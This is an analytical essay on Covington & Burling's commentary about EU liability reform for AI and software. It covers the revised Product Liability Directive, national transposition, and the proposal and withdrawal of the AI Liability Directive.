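# Covington &amp; Burling's analysis of EU product liability and AI liability reform

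## The EU liability reforms and Covington's writing on them

Covington & Burling is a law firm founded in the United States, with a practice in Brussels. Since 2019 its lawyers have published blog posts and client alerts on who pays under European Union (EU) law when software, particularly artificial intelligence (AI), injures people or damages their property. Since then, the EU has replaced its 1985 product liability law, adopted a law on the safety of AI systems, and proposed and then dropped a law on lawsuits over AI.

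The firm's posts are a reasonable place to start for a reader who wants to follow these reforms. They are mostly short, and they cover the process from the first expert advice to the national laws that must be in place by 9 December 2026. The latest post, which Covington last updated on 17 August 2026, describes laws and bills from eleven member states, and few readers could study all of those in the original languages. However, the firm advises the kind of company that an injured person would sue, so it is not a neutral observer.

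### Fault, defects and proof

Suppose a robot lawnmower runs over a neighbour's foot. In a fault-based claim, she has to show that the defendant breached a duty, usually a duty to take care, for example because the maker skipped tests of the sensor that should have stopped the blades. Under strict liability she does not have to show carelessness, so a maker who tested the mower with great care may still have to pay. The EU's 1985 directive on defective products (Directive 85/374/EEC) already imposes strict liability. According to another law firm's note, Wiggin's *EU Parliament Committees vote on amendments to proposed Product Liability Directive*, the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault.

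Either way, the neighbour would struggle to prove her case, because the evidence is in the mower's software and the maker's files, and she has access to neither. Lawmakers have two common remedies for this. A disclosure order is a court order that a party hand over evidence it holds, here the mower's logs and the test records. A rebuttable presumption is a fact the court takes as proved unless the other side disproves it. If the maker ignored the disclosure order, for instance, the court might presume that the mower was defective. The maker could still win, but it would have the burden of proving that the mower was not defective, and with it much of the cost of hiring experts.

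An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive sets a binding result that each member state must write into its own national law. This step is called transposition, and the resulting national laws can differ.

### The three laws

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) sets duties for providers, who develop AI systems and place them on the market, and for deployers, who use them professionally. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which fall into categories the Act defines. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and Covington noted that its duties begin to apply in stages. The Act does not give injured people a right to compensation.

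The revised Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even when they are not at fault, and it now counts software, including AI, as a product. The Council of the EU adopted it on 10 October 2024. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones.

The AI Liability Directive would have helped with claims based on fault, such as one against a gardening company that used the mower carelessly. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it on 28 September 2022, the same day as the revised Product Liability Directive. The European Parliament's legislative summary, *AI liability directive*, describes the proposal's two main tools: a rebuttable "presumption of causality" and a power for national courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems.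 The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

### The problem of proof and the 2019 expert report

The European Commission asked a group of outside experts, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, whether existing liability law could cope with AI and other new technologies. One half of the group published its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, on 21 November 2019. The report started from the point that safety rules cannot prevent every accident, so some victims will always need to seek compensation. Apart from product liability and a few special sectors, national law governed these claims. The experts thought the national rules gave victims at least basic protection, but they worried that some victims of AI would receive less compensation than people hurt in an equivalent way by a human being or an ordinary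 machine.

Lisa Peets, Marty Hansen and Paul Maynard summarised the report for Covington and used causation as their example. Proving that an AI tool caused the damage may require an analysis of complex code, which many victims cannot afford. Establishing why a trained model failed to recognise a foot is much harder than inspecting a snapped mower blade. The experts added that such systems may also change through updates or learning while in use.

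The experts nonetheless proposed adjusting existing law rather than overhauling it. They saw no need to give autonomous systems legal personality, which would let a victim sue the machine itself, as one can sue a company. The Covington lawyers explained the objection that the machine would need its own funds to pay claims, and those funds would in effect cap what victims could recover.

The experts defined an operator as whoever controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from it. They recommended strict liability for operators only where the technology creates risks comparable to those that already attract it. In practice that mostly means machines that move in public spaces, such as drones and self-driving cars. Other operators would be liable for failing to choose, monitor or maintain a system properly. They would also be liable for an autonomous tool as an employer is for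 an employee.

The victim would generally still have to prove what caused the harm, but the experts wanted exceptions. The most lasting one applies when a company breaks a safety rule and the damage is of the kind the rule exists to prevent. The company would then have to disprove causation, fault or the existence of a defect. For example, if the mower's maker had ignored a cybersecurity rule and a hacker then steered the machine into the neighbour, the maker would have to show that its breach was not the cause. Both of the Commission's 2022 proposals contained a version of this idea.

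Covington's summary is slightly imprecise in saying that the burden of proof reverses "if damage was caused by a breach of some other set of rules", because a victim who could already show that would hardly need help proving causation.

The post's omissions matter more. Covington's list of key findings leaves out several of the experts' recommendations. The experts wanted strict liability for producers to "play a key role" in compensating for defects in both physical and digital products. They would have extended it to defects that appear after sale, for as long as the producer controls the updates. They would also have denied producers the development risk defence, the argument that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. And they wanted producers to build in logging where appropriate, with missing logs counting against the defendant. Someone who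 read only the post might conclude that the experts wanted strict liability for drones, cars and little else. The reason for the omissions may be innocent, since the post's closing paragraph points to the other half of the expert group, which was working on the 1985 directive, as a likely source of more concrete proposals.

### The publications and their authors

The firm's main pieces on the subject, in order of date, are these:

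- 2019: the post by Peets, Hansen and Maynard on the expert report.
- 12 October 2022: Cooper (2022), in *European Commission Publishes Directive on the Liability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, summarised both proposals two weeks after their publication. Dan Cooper's co-authors were Peets, Nicholas Shepherd and Anna Sophia Oberschelp de Meneses.
- 12 October 2023: Covington's *EU Legislative Update on the New Product Liability Directive* (2023), by Bithia Large, Louise Freeman and Tom Cusworth, deals with amendments that two European Parliament committees had agreed three days earlier.
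- 14 March 2024, updated in October 2024: Covington's *What Can You Expect From the New Product Liability Directive* (2024) is a client alert and the most detailed of the pieces. It goes through the revised directive topic by topic, from scope to defences.
- 1 October 2024: Covington's *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive*, by Kristof Van Quathem, Freeman, Cooper and Oberschelp de Meneses, reports advice from the Parliament's research service to turn the proposal into a regulation covering all software.
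- 10 March 2025: Freeman (2025), in *The Future of the AI Liability Directive*, called that future "uncertain", a month after the Commission had listed the proposal for withdrawal. She wrote with Peets, Hansen and Madelaine Harrington.
- Mid-2025: Covington's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High Risk AI Systems*, by Oberschelp de Meneses, Freeman, Cooper and Ryoko Matsumoto, discusses a study written for the Parliament, Bertolini (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*.
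- 27 October 2025, updated to August 2026: Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, follow transposition country by country. The colleagues are Cooper, Moritz Hüsch, Paul Wolpert and Virginie de France.

Covington revises old posts in place, so their dates need some care. The firm updated the transposition post at least twice in 2026, on 19 June and 17 August, but it still carries its original date of October 2025. The post of 1 October 2024 now opens with a note that the AI Liability Directive has been withdrawn. Further down, it still contains the mistaken claim that the Parliament and the Council informally agreed the text of that directive in December 2023. Their agreement that month was on the Product Liability Directive. In *Product Liability Directive*, written for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties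 on the day of the deal, Shrishak (2023) noted that only the product liability proposal had moved forward.

The eight pieces were written by lawyers in several Covington offices, not just Brussels. Freeman, who co-wrote five of them, is a London litigator, and Large and Maynard also work in London. Hüsch and Wolpert are in Frankfurt, Shepherd is in Washington, and Peets divides her time between London and Brussels. Van Quathem and Cooper have the clearest Belgian connections. Van Quathem is admitted to practice in Belgium, and Cooper, who is qualified there and in other countries, heads the privacy team described in the Legal 500 directory entry *Covington & Burling LLP*. Technology and privacy lawyers wrote the 2019 and 2022 posts, and litigators joined in from October 2023, as the subject moved from policy ideas towards rules that claimants could use in court.

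### The firm's commercial standpoint

Freeman's profile on the firm's blog describes her work as "defending clients targeted in proposed opt-out and opt-in claims", which are class actions, in which many people sue together. Peets's profile lists "legislative advocacy" alongside compliance and investigations, and mentions more than two decades of work with well-known technology companies. The posts usually end with an offer of services. In the 2024 alert, Covington offered companies legal advice and also help with "engaging with Member States and/or the European Commission" on how they implement the revised directive.

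The firm has a sizeable public policy business. According to *About Covington* (2026), its entry in the Best in Brussels directory of advisers, it offers clients "strategic advice and advocacy" and has six full-time public policy lawyers and nine senior advisers. Its key clients include Microsoft, Cisco and Johnson & Johnson. The directory's previous edition named some of the advisers, including Elżbieta Bieńkowska, a former European commissioner for the internal market.

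This standpoint shows more in the firm's wording than in its account of the law. The transposition post calls the revised directive "claimant-friendly". The 2023 update describes a proposal to let defendants request evidence as a "rebalancing effort", which presupposes that the Commission's draft leaned too far towards claimants. In the 2024 alert, the firm predicted that "well-funded claimant lawyers" would make strategic use of tools designed for individual consumers. That may well prove true, but it is also what a firm that sells defence work would want its clients to consider. A consumer organisation could describe the same rules as overdue help for people who cannot otherwise prove their case. However, clients pay for advice they can rely on, so the firm has a strong reason to report accurately what the rules require.

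Covington's writing on the two liability directives is separate from any lobbying it may have done on them. The firm has been in the EU Transparency Register, the official list of organisations that seek to influence EU policy, since 15 May 2015, under number 083671317381-09. The LobbyFacts page *Covington & Burling LLP (Covington)*, which republishes register data, lists declared lobbying costs of €1,000,000 to €1,249,999 for the year to September 2018, and 25 lobbyists, equivalent to 11 full-time posts. LobbyFacts warns that both figures are unusually high and that the firm may have over-declared them. They also predate the two proposals by four years. In the register, the firm includes technology, life sciences and privacy among its policy interests, but does not mention product liability.

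The closest thing to a link between Covington and the campaign against the AI Liability Directive is the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for software companies. An older Best in Brussels entry for the firm lists the alliance as a client, alongside Meta, Microsoft and Uber. On 29 January 2025, BSA (2025) and other industry groups called on the EU to withdraw the directive, two weeks before the Commission announced that it planned to do so. But the two most recent editions of the directory do not list the alliance among the firm's key clients, and the alliance's announcement does not mention Covington. This evidence is too weak to support a claim that the firm worked on the campaign.

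## The revised Product Liability Directive

In its 2024 client alert, Covington predicted that the revised directive would "substantially change" product liability in the EU. The alert is mostly reliable, but it omits or misstates a few points that matter in a lawsuit.

The start date has since moved by one day. As first published, the directive applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive applied to products placed on the market before that date, so neither covered products placed on the market on 9 December itself. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed "after 9 December" to "after 8 December", and the Official Journal published the correction in May 2026.

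### Software and AI as products

Under the 1985 directive, lawyers could argue over whether software was a "product". Covington tells its clients that standalone software, including AI, now clearly is one. The Council of the EU's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs that guide courts but do not bind them. Under these recitals, software is a product however it is delivered, whether it runs in the cloud or on the user's own device, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

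Information is not a product, however, so nobody can bring a product liability claim over bad advice in an e-book. This distinction could be hard to apply to chatbots. If a chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose of a medicine, the claimant will argue that the answer came from defective software, and the developer may argue that it is information. Covington does not discuss this problem.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who posts code in a public repository is not liable under it. Under recital 14, supplying software in exchange for personal data rather than money still counts as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If the maker of a robot lawnmower builds a volunteer's code into its machine, the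 maker is liable for defects in that code and the volunteer is not.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect, and they must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

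Liability also continues after the sale for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. It covers defects that an update introduces and defects that remain because a safety update is missing, much as the expert group had recommended in 2019. But a court may reduce the compensation of an owner who negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the accident.

### Who can be sued, and for what

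The neighbour whose foot the mower ran over can sue even though she never bought the machine, because the directive protects any individual, not only consumers. She would first sue the manufacturer. If the fault lies in vision software from another company, she can sue that company too, provided the mower's maker agreed to the software's integration. Either company may have to pay her in full and then try to recover a share from the other. A company that puts its own brand on someone else's product also counts as a manufacturer. So does one that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it, which may include some companies that retrain AI models they have bought.

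If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the neighbour can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Covington also lists the fulfilment service provider, which stores, packs or ships goods for others. Under Article 8 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), that company is liable only if there is no importer or authorised representative in the EU. A shop or other distributor is liable only if she cannot identify any of these companies and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request.

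The same rule can apply to an online platform, but only if the platform presents the product in a way that would make an average consumer think the seller is the platform itself or a trader under its control. Covington's alert says only that platforms may be liable "in certain circumstances".

The directive covers these kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
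- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- the destruction or corruption of data, unless the owner uses the data for work, even in part.

Compensation covers financial consequences such as medical bills and lost income, as well as pain and suffering where national law allows. The €500 minimum for property damage no longer applies, as Januschewsky (2026) told fellow small software makers in Austria in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Losing data does not always cause a financial loss, so someone who can restore deleted family photos from a free backup has nothing to claim.

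Covington names three kinds of harm that the directive excludes: pure economic loss (money lost without any injury, damaged property or lost data), privacy infringements and discrimination. If a recruitment tool rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity, she has no claim under this directive, even if the tool is defective. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the first exclusion to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses the customer's money. People can still sue for the excluded harms under other laws, such as contract or data protection law.

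### The route to a judgment

As under the 1985 directive, the burden of proof starts with the claimant, but the new law makes it easier to meet at several stages.

The neighbour can first ask for disclosure. She has to present enough facts and evidence, perhaps photographs, a witness and reports of similar accidents, to make her claim plausible. The court then orders the maker to hand over relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form, so she might not have to decipher raw sensor logs.

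Covington warns that the directive does not protect legally privileged material, such as a company's confidential exchanges with its lawyers, unless national law does. That is true of the articles, but recital 42 lists privilege among the things courts should protect when they decide what a defendant must disclose, so the risk is probably smaller than Covington suggests.

The court must presume that the product is defective if any one of these conditions holds:

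- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered (the AI Act contains some such rules);
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

The recitals give a glass bottle that explodes in normal use as an example of an obvious malfunction. They also treat a product that lacks legally required logging as breaking a safety rule. This is a weaker version of the 2019 experts' proposal on missing logs.

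Once the claimant has established that the product is defective, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. For example, if the mower's obstacle sensor is defective and the mower has run over a foot, the maker has to show that something else caused the injury.

A further presumption, the most important one for AI, helps claimants who still cannot prove their case after disclosure. If a claimant faces "excessive difficulties", particularly because the case is technically or scientifically complex, she needs to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. The court must then presume that point. Recital 48 names machine learning as a source of complexity and says that a claimant need not explain how an AI system works or why it makes her case harder to prove. She must argue, but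 need not prove, that the difficulties exist.

The defendant can rebut every one of these presumptions, and it can also dispute that the claimant's difficulties are excessive.

### How the text changed

The word "likely" survived an attempt to replace it. On 9 October 2023, two European Parliament committees voted by 33 to 2 for a text under which the claimant would only have had to show that a defect, or its role in the damage, was "possible". Covington reported this on its blog Inside Global Tech, along with several other amendments. They met different fates:

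| Point | Commission's draft (2022) | Committees' text (2023) | Final directive (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a claimant in excessive difficulties must show | Defect or causation is likely | Defect or causation is possible | Defect or causation is likely |
| Who can request disclosure | Claimants | Claimants and defendants | Claimants and defendants |
| Small software makers | No exemption | Exempt from liability | Liable, but business customers can agree not to recover costs from them |
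| Non-commercial open-source software | Excluded in the recitals | Excluded in the articles | Excluded in the articles |

The change back to "likely" helped defendants. Almost any AI system involved in an accident could have been defective, so under the committees' text the maker would have had to disprove a defect in nearly every complex case. "Likely" helps claimants more in some countries than in others. The recitals contrast it with the high degree of probability that many national courts demand, but in Ireland civil claimants already need to show only that their case is more likely than not, so the presumption may add little there.

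### More lawsuits, or too little protection?

Covington expects the directive to increase litigation and names medicines and medical devices, technology, and food and drink as areas where this may happen. Organisations that sue on behalf of many people can also use the directive's tools for individual claimants, including under national laws based on the EU's 2020 directive on representative actions. A group with outside funding could pay experts to study the disclosed evidence once and use the results for thousands of claimants. In its transposition post, Covington adds that member states must publish final judgments from their higher courts, which could encourage further claims.

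The argument is plausible, and the end of the €500 minimum strengthens it, because small losses add up in a group claim. *Product liability extended*, by DIHK, the umbrella body of Germany's chambers of commerce, also expects people to become more willing to sue. Both forecasts come from the defendants' side, though, and neither includes a number. For AI, the exclusions should make group claims less likely. An AI system can most easily harm thousands of people in the same way by leaking their data, discriminating against them or losing their money, and none of these is enough for a claim. A faulty update that wipes private files from many computers would be a better case for a group action.

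Any increase will also take time. The 1985 directive still covers products already on the market, and people generally have ten years from a product's launch to bring a claim. AI systems may come under the new rules sooner than most goods because, under the recitals, a system counts as newly supplied when an update or its own continued learning substantially modifies it. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects the practical effects to become clear only after the first judgments, since courts still have to decide when a software error justifies compensation.

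Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had the opposite worry, calling the agreed text "a lost opportunity" in December 2023 because the burden of proof still fell on injured people. Shrishak would have reversed it for products such as AI systems. Without the AI Liability Directive, claimants now depend entirely on national courts applying the presumption for difficult cases. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reported renewed calls for AI liability rules in October 2026.

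Covington's alert says the bar for the presumptions appears "low", and Shrishak, the firm's critic, disagrees. Shrishak is right that the burden starts with the victim, and the recitals confirm that lawmakers deliberately avoided reversing it. But Shrishak wrote that courts "could" presume a defect, whereas the final text requires them to once the conditions are met. Courts still have discretion over what counts as "excessive" and "likely". Depending on how strictly they interpret those words, the presumption could be almost useless to someone injured by an AI system, or it could bring the law close to what Shrishak wanted.

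### Where the alert departs from the directive

Covington presents disclosure as a tool for claimants and does not mention that defendants have it too. Under Article 9(2) of the directive, a defendant can obtain relevant evidence from the claimant if it shows that it needs the evidence to counter the claim. For instance, the mower's maker could ask for the neighbour's video of the accident. The omission is odd, since the firm had reported the committees' proposal for such a right a year earlier and its clients stand to benefit. The defendant's right is weaker than the claimant's, however, because a defendant that withholds evidence faces a presumption that its product is defective, while the directive sets no comparable penalty for a claimant who refuses.

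The alert is also misleading about the development risk defence, which protects a manufacturer from liability for defects that could not be discovered with the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what the company itself knew. Covington says that member states "have discretion to omit" this defence, but Article 18 gives them much less freedom. A state whose law already denies the defence can keep its rule if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state that wants a new restriction must limit it to specific categories of product, justify it in the public interest and keep it proportionate. It must also notify the Commission and then wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion.

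A country that has always allowed the defence cannot now abolish it for all products, although it might be able to do so for some, such as surgical robots. The alert therefore overstates the risk of losing the defence, which matters to a company deciding where to launch an AI product. Covington still wrote in its August 2026 update that states may "retain or abolish" it. Shrishak, of the civil liberties group, was more accurate in 2023, noting that states could remove the defence only for certain sectors and on public interest grounds.

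The alert makes a smaller error about updates. It states that the development risk defence is unavailable when the defect comes from a missing safety update, but Article 11(2) attaches that exception to a different defence, that the defect arose only after the product went on sale. A manufacturer that neglected a known security flaw can use neither defence, since it can hardly claim that nobody could have discovered the flaw. But if the flaw was undiscoverable, the wording of Article 11 appears to leave the development risk defence available.

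### National laws on the eve of the deadline

A claimant's position depends on whether her country has transposed the directive. In June 2026, Covington (2025) listed only Hungary as having adopted a law. By 17 August, Covington had added Croatia and Lithuania. Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden had published bills. A June survey by another law firm, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), found no significant public progress in 13 states, including France, Spain and Poland. Lithuania was also among the 13 but had adopted a law by August, so a country can move quickly once it starts.

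Germany has since adopted a law too. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced the parliamentary vote for 8 October, and the Bundestag passed the bill that week. The new rules apply there from 9 December. Austria will almost certainly be late. Its consultation on a draft ran until 12 November, and Januschewsky reported on 4 December that parliament had still not received a government bill.

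The directive is supposed to produce the same level of protection across the EU, but the national texts already differ in ways that affect AI. Of the eleven countries in Covington's August update, nine keep the development risk defence, some with exceptions for particular sectors. Finland's draft omits it, as Finnish law already did. A developer whose model fails in a way no researcher could have foreseen might therefore avoid liability in Sweden but have to pay in Finland. Shrishak objects to the defence because industry has most of the data and computing power for AI safety research. If companies do less of that research, fewer defects become discoverable, so the defence covers more defects.

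Finland's draft is less generous to claimants on disclosure than Denmark's. An injured person may need a document that does not exist yet, such as a table of every time a mower's software failed to recognise a person. Denmark's draft expressly allows courts to order a defendant to compile such a document from information it already has. Finland's draft lets courts decide how a party presents existing evidence but does not let them require new material, and it rules out fines to enforce such orders. The Danish approach is closer to recital 42, which says evidence includes documents a defendant has to create by compiling or classifying information it holds.

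Another difference, which Covington's update does not mention, may matter more than either of these. According to Faegre Drinker, the Finnish and Swedish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the test for the presumption in difficult cases, so ordinary difficulties would be enough. In a claim about an AI system, this would remove one of the defendant's main grounds for resisting the presumption. The change may not survive a legal challenge, because Article 3 forbids member states to be more protective than the directive unless the directive allows it.

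The last difference concerns small software companies. Under Article 12(2), a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product cannot recover compensation from that company if it agreed in their contract not to. Covington reported in August that the German and Slovak drafts leave this rule out. The omission has limited effect, at least in Germany, where the rule is unnecessary according to the draft's explanatory memorandum because contract law already allows such agreements. The directive's rule also protects only companies that have negotiated such an agreement, and the injured person can still sue those companies directly.

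## The AI Liability Directive, from proposal to withdrawal

The AI Liability Directive could have helped a job applicant rejected by a recruitment tool because of her ethnicity. She has no claim under the revised Product Liability Directive. The proposal covered any harm that national law compensates, including discrimination and lost money, and both companies and individuals could have relied on it. It created no new right to sue, so the applicant would still have brought a fault-based claim under her country's law, but that claim would have been easier to prove.

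The European Commission argued in the explanatory memorandum to its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) that AI adds a step to such claims. Normally the claimant shows that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness harmed her. When an AI system is involved, she has to show that the carelessness affected the system's output and that the output caused the damage. The link between carelessness and output is usually the harder one to prove, because it depends on how the model works internally.

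The Commission also had a commercial motive. In a 2020 survey, 43% of companies that planned to use AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle, making it the most commonly named. The Commission estimated that the directive would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025.

### Disclosure and the penalty for refusing

Covington summarised the draft in October 2022 on its blog Inside Privacy. The post is a fair introduction, but some of its details differ from the legal text.

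The proposed directive let courts order disclosure of evidence only for high-risk AI systems. Covington's *New AI Liability Rules*, an undated flyer for clients, lists systems that assess job applicants as an example. An applicant could first ask the employer or the tool's developer for evidence. If they refused, she could ask a court to order disclosure, even before deciding whether to sue. As under the revised Product Liability Directive, her claim had to be plausible and the order necessary and proportionate. The court had to take trade secrets into account. Once she had sued the employer, she could also seek an order against the developer, but only after making every proportionate attempt to get the evidence from the employer.

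A defendant that ignored an order to disclose evidence would have faced a rebuttable presumption that it had breached the duty the evidence concerned. For example, if a developer withheld its records on training data, the court would have presumed that the data fell short of the AI Act's quality standards.

In its post, Covington wrote that a court "may" presume a breach, and mentioned only breaches of the AI Act. Under Article 3(5), reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, the court "shall" presume a breach, and the duty can come from any EU or national law. The flyer is correct on both points. The post also makes the presumption too broad in one respect, by not limiting it to defendants in an actual damages claim. A company that defied an order obtained by someone still deciding whether to sue would not have faced the presumption.

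### What the claimant still had to prove

Article 4 dealt with the link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output. The court had to presume that link if three conditions held:

- the defendant had breached a duty directly intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred;
- it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output, or the system's failure to produce one;
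- the claimant had proved that the output, or the lack of one, caused the damage.

Covington's post leaves out the last condition, so a reader could think the presumption covered every causal step from carelessness to harm. The job applicant would still have had to prove that the tool's output harmed her. The employer might reply that she lacked a required qualification and would have been rejected anyway.

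A developer of a high-risk system could trigger the presumption only by breaching one of five AI Act requirements: training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or prompt correction of faults. A deployer, which the draft called a "user", could trigger it by ignoring the instructions or feeding the system irrelevant data. Failing to file paperwork was not enough to trigger the presumption.

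The presumption also did not apply to high-risk systems if the defendant showed that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link herself. Covington mentions this exception, but not that the defendant had to establish it. The Commission hoped the exception would encourage companies to keep good records and hand them over.

For systems that are not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court considered it "excessively difficult" for the claimant to prove the link. Covington wrote that the presumption also covered these systems but did not mention this condition. If a gardening company let a robot mower that was not high-risk work outside the permitted area, and it ran over a neighbour's foot, the neighbour could not have obtained a disclosure order under the directive. She would also have had to persuade the court that explaining the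 mower's behaviour was excessively difficult, though she could easily prove that the mower caused her injury.

Recital 15 contained a large gap that the post does not mention. The directive would not have covered damage caused by a human decision if the AI system had only given advice. If a recruiter read the tool's score and then rejected an applicant, the applicant might have lost the directive's help altogether. The Commission reasoned that tracing harm to a human decision is no harder when an AI system has given advice. Cristina Frattone disagreed in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), because people often follow such advice without checking it. She thought courts could have narrowed the gap by using the EU Court of Justice's *Schufa* judgment, a case on profiling, to hold that a decision is not really a human one if the system's advice substantially shaped it.

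The draft left strict liability to a later Commission review. The Commission had considered combining it with compulsory insurance for particularly risky uses of AI, but most of the businesses that responded to its consultation thought strict liability disproportionate. Covington dated the review to five years after the directive's entry into force, but Article 5 set it for five years after the transposition deadline, which was two years after entry into force. Companies would therefore have had seven years before the review, rather than five.

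### The 2024 impact assessment

The European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee was not satisfied with the Commission's analysis and asked the Parliament's research service for another. The resulting assessment, *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* by the outside expert Philipp Hacker (2024), criticised the Commission for considering too few options and for cutting short its study of costs and benefits, especially those of strict liability. Hacker still thought the directive was needed, but wanted it to be much broader.

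Covington reported his main recommendations on 1 October 2024:

- The directive should become a regulation.
- It should cover all software.
- The rules for high-risk systems should extend to general-purpose AI, self-driving vehicles and more kinds of insurance software.
- Claimants other than competitors should be able to obtain disclosure by showing that they suffered harm and that an AI system was involved. They might also have to show that it was "not implausible" that the system caused the harm.
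- Courts should presume causation when a provider or deployer fails in its duty of human oversight.
- Companies along the supply chain should share liability. One option was to presume equal shares, and another was to ban contract terms that stop companies further down the chain from recovering costs from the others.

The oversight proposal would have filled a gap in the Commission's draft, which included a presumption about the link between fault and output but left the claimant to prove the link between output and damage. When a recruitment tool wrongly rejects someone and nobody checks the result, the missing check allows the output to do harm but does not cause it to be produced, so the Commission's presumption would not help. Hacker therefore proposed a presumption that extended to the link between output and damage. Covington's explanation is muddled because it starts with that link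 but ends with poor oversight as the presumed cause of the output.

Another law firm's summary, Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*, supports Covington's account of most of these points but differs on systems that the AI Act bans. Covington reported that the rules for high-risk systems would extend to them, whereas Linklaters reported that Hacker wanted strict liability for any damage they cause, with no chance of rebuttal. That is a much heavier burden, which matters to a company unsure whether its product is legal. Linklaters also called some of the recommendations "extremely far-reaching and controversial", particularly the regulation and strict liability, because they would interfere deeply with national law.

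The official record confirms that Covington's post wrongly dates an informal agreement on the AI Liability Directive to December 2023. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an information note of 24 January, reports that member states' representatives had confirmed the agreement of 14 December 2023, which was on liability for defective products (file 2022/0302). The AI Liability Directive was file 2022/0303, and the European Parliament's summary of that file mentions only preliminary discussions in a Council working party.

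Covington's post would have led clients to think the law was nearly finished, when governments had barely started on it. But the post also reported that the Council was still asking governments basic questions about the presumption of causality, with answers due by 11 October.

In the original version of the post, Covington also said that the Legal Affairs Committee was expected to decide that month whether to ask for a regulation instead. The current version omits that paragraph. When the committee exchanged views on 5 December, its members disagreed about whether the EU needed common rules at all.

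### From a timetable to a withdrawal

On 21 January 2025, Axel Voss, the German conservative MEP steering the proposal through Parliament, set out a timetable for adopting it by February 2026. A six-week consultation opened on 3 February 2025. On 11 February, the Commission published its work programme for the year, which listed the proposal for withdrawal.

In March, Freeman and her Covington co-authors wrote that the proposal "could theoretically still be revived" but that its future was uncertain. A coalition of governments strongly opposed it in the Council. Voss criticised the plan to withdraw it, but prominent members of his group, the centre-right European People's Party, did not want the directive either.

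That reading was sensible, though perhaps slightly generous. On 20 May, Parliament's Internal Market Committee voted 32 to 15 to reject the text, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*. Before his draft report was due in June, even Voss told colleagues that he would consider dropping the file if it brought no added value, according to Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025.

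Parliament could have challenged the withdrawal in court, but Frattone had warned that the judges would probably uphold it if the Commission gave adequate reasons. On 3 December the Legal Affairs Committee decided overwhelmingly not to sue. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, attributed this mainly to the centre-right, and added that progressive members did not want to harm their case in another lawsuit.

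### Why the Commission gave up

The Commission's official reason for the withdrawal was "no foreseeable agreement". Covington quoted those three words but not the rest of the sentence, in which the Commission said it would assess whether to table another proposal or choose a different approach. The rest appears in a February 2025 report by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It was useful for companies planning ahead because it meant that AI liability rules might return in another form.

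The governments were reluctant, and more than two years after the proposal, the Council had not got beyond preliminary talks. But this is weaker evidence of deadlock than it seems, because nobody had really tried to reach an agreement yet. The institutions had suspended discussions until they adopted the AI Act, and Parliament did not yet have a position. Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, had expressed interest in continuing.

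Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, gave another reason for the withdrawal, arguing that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). The draft did set only minimum rules, which countries could exceed. But in 2022 the Commission had argued that without EU rules companies would face 27 different liability regimes, and withdrawing the directive leaves those differences in place. Hacker had shared the concern about fragmentation, but he proposed a regulation instead.

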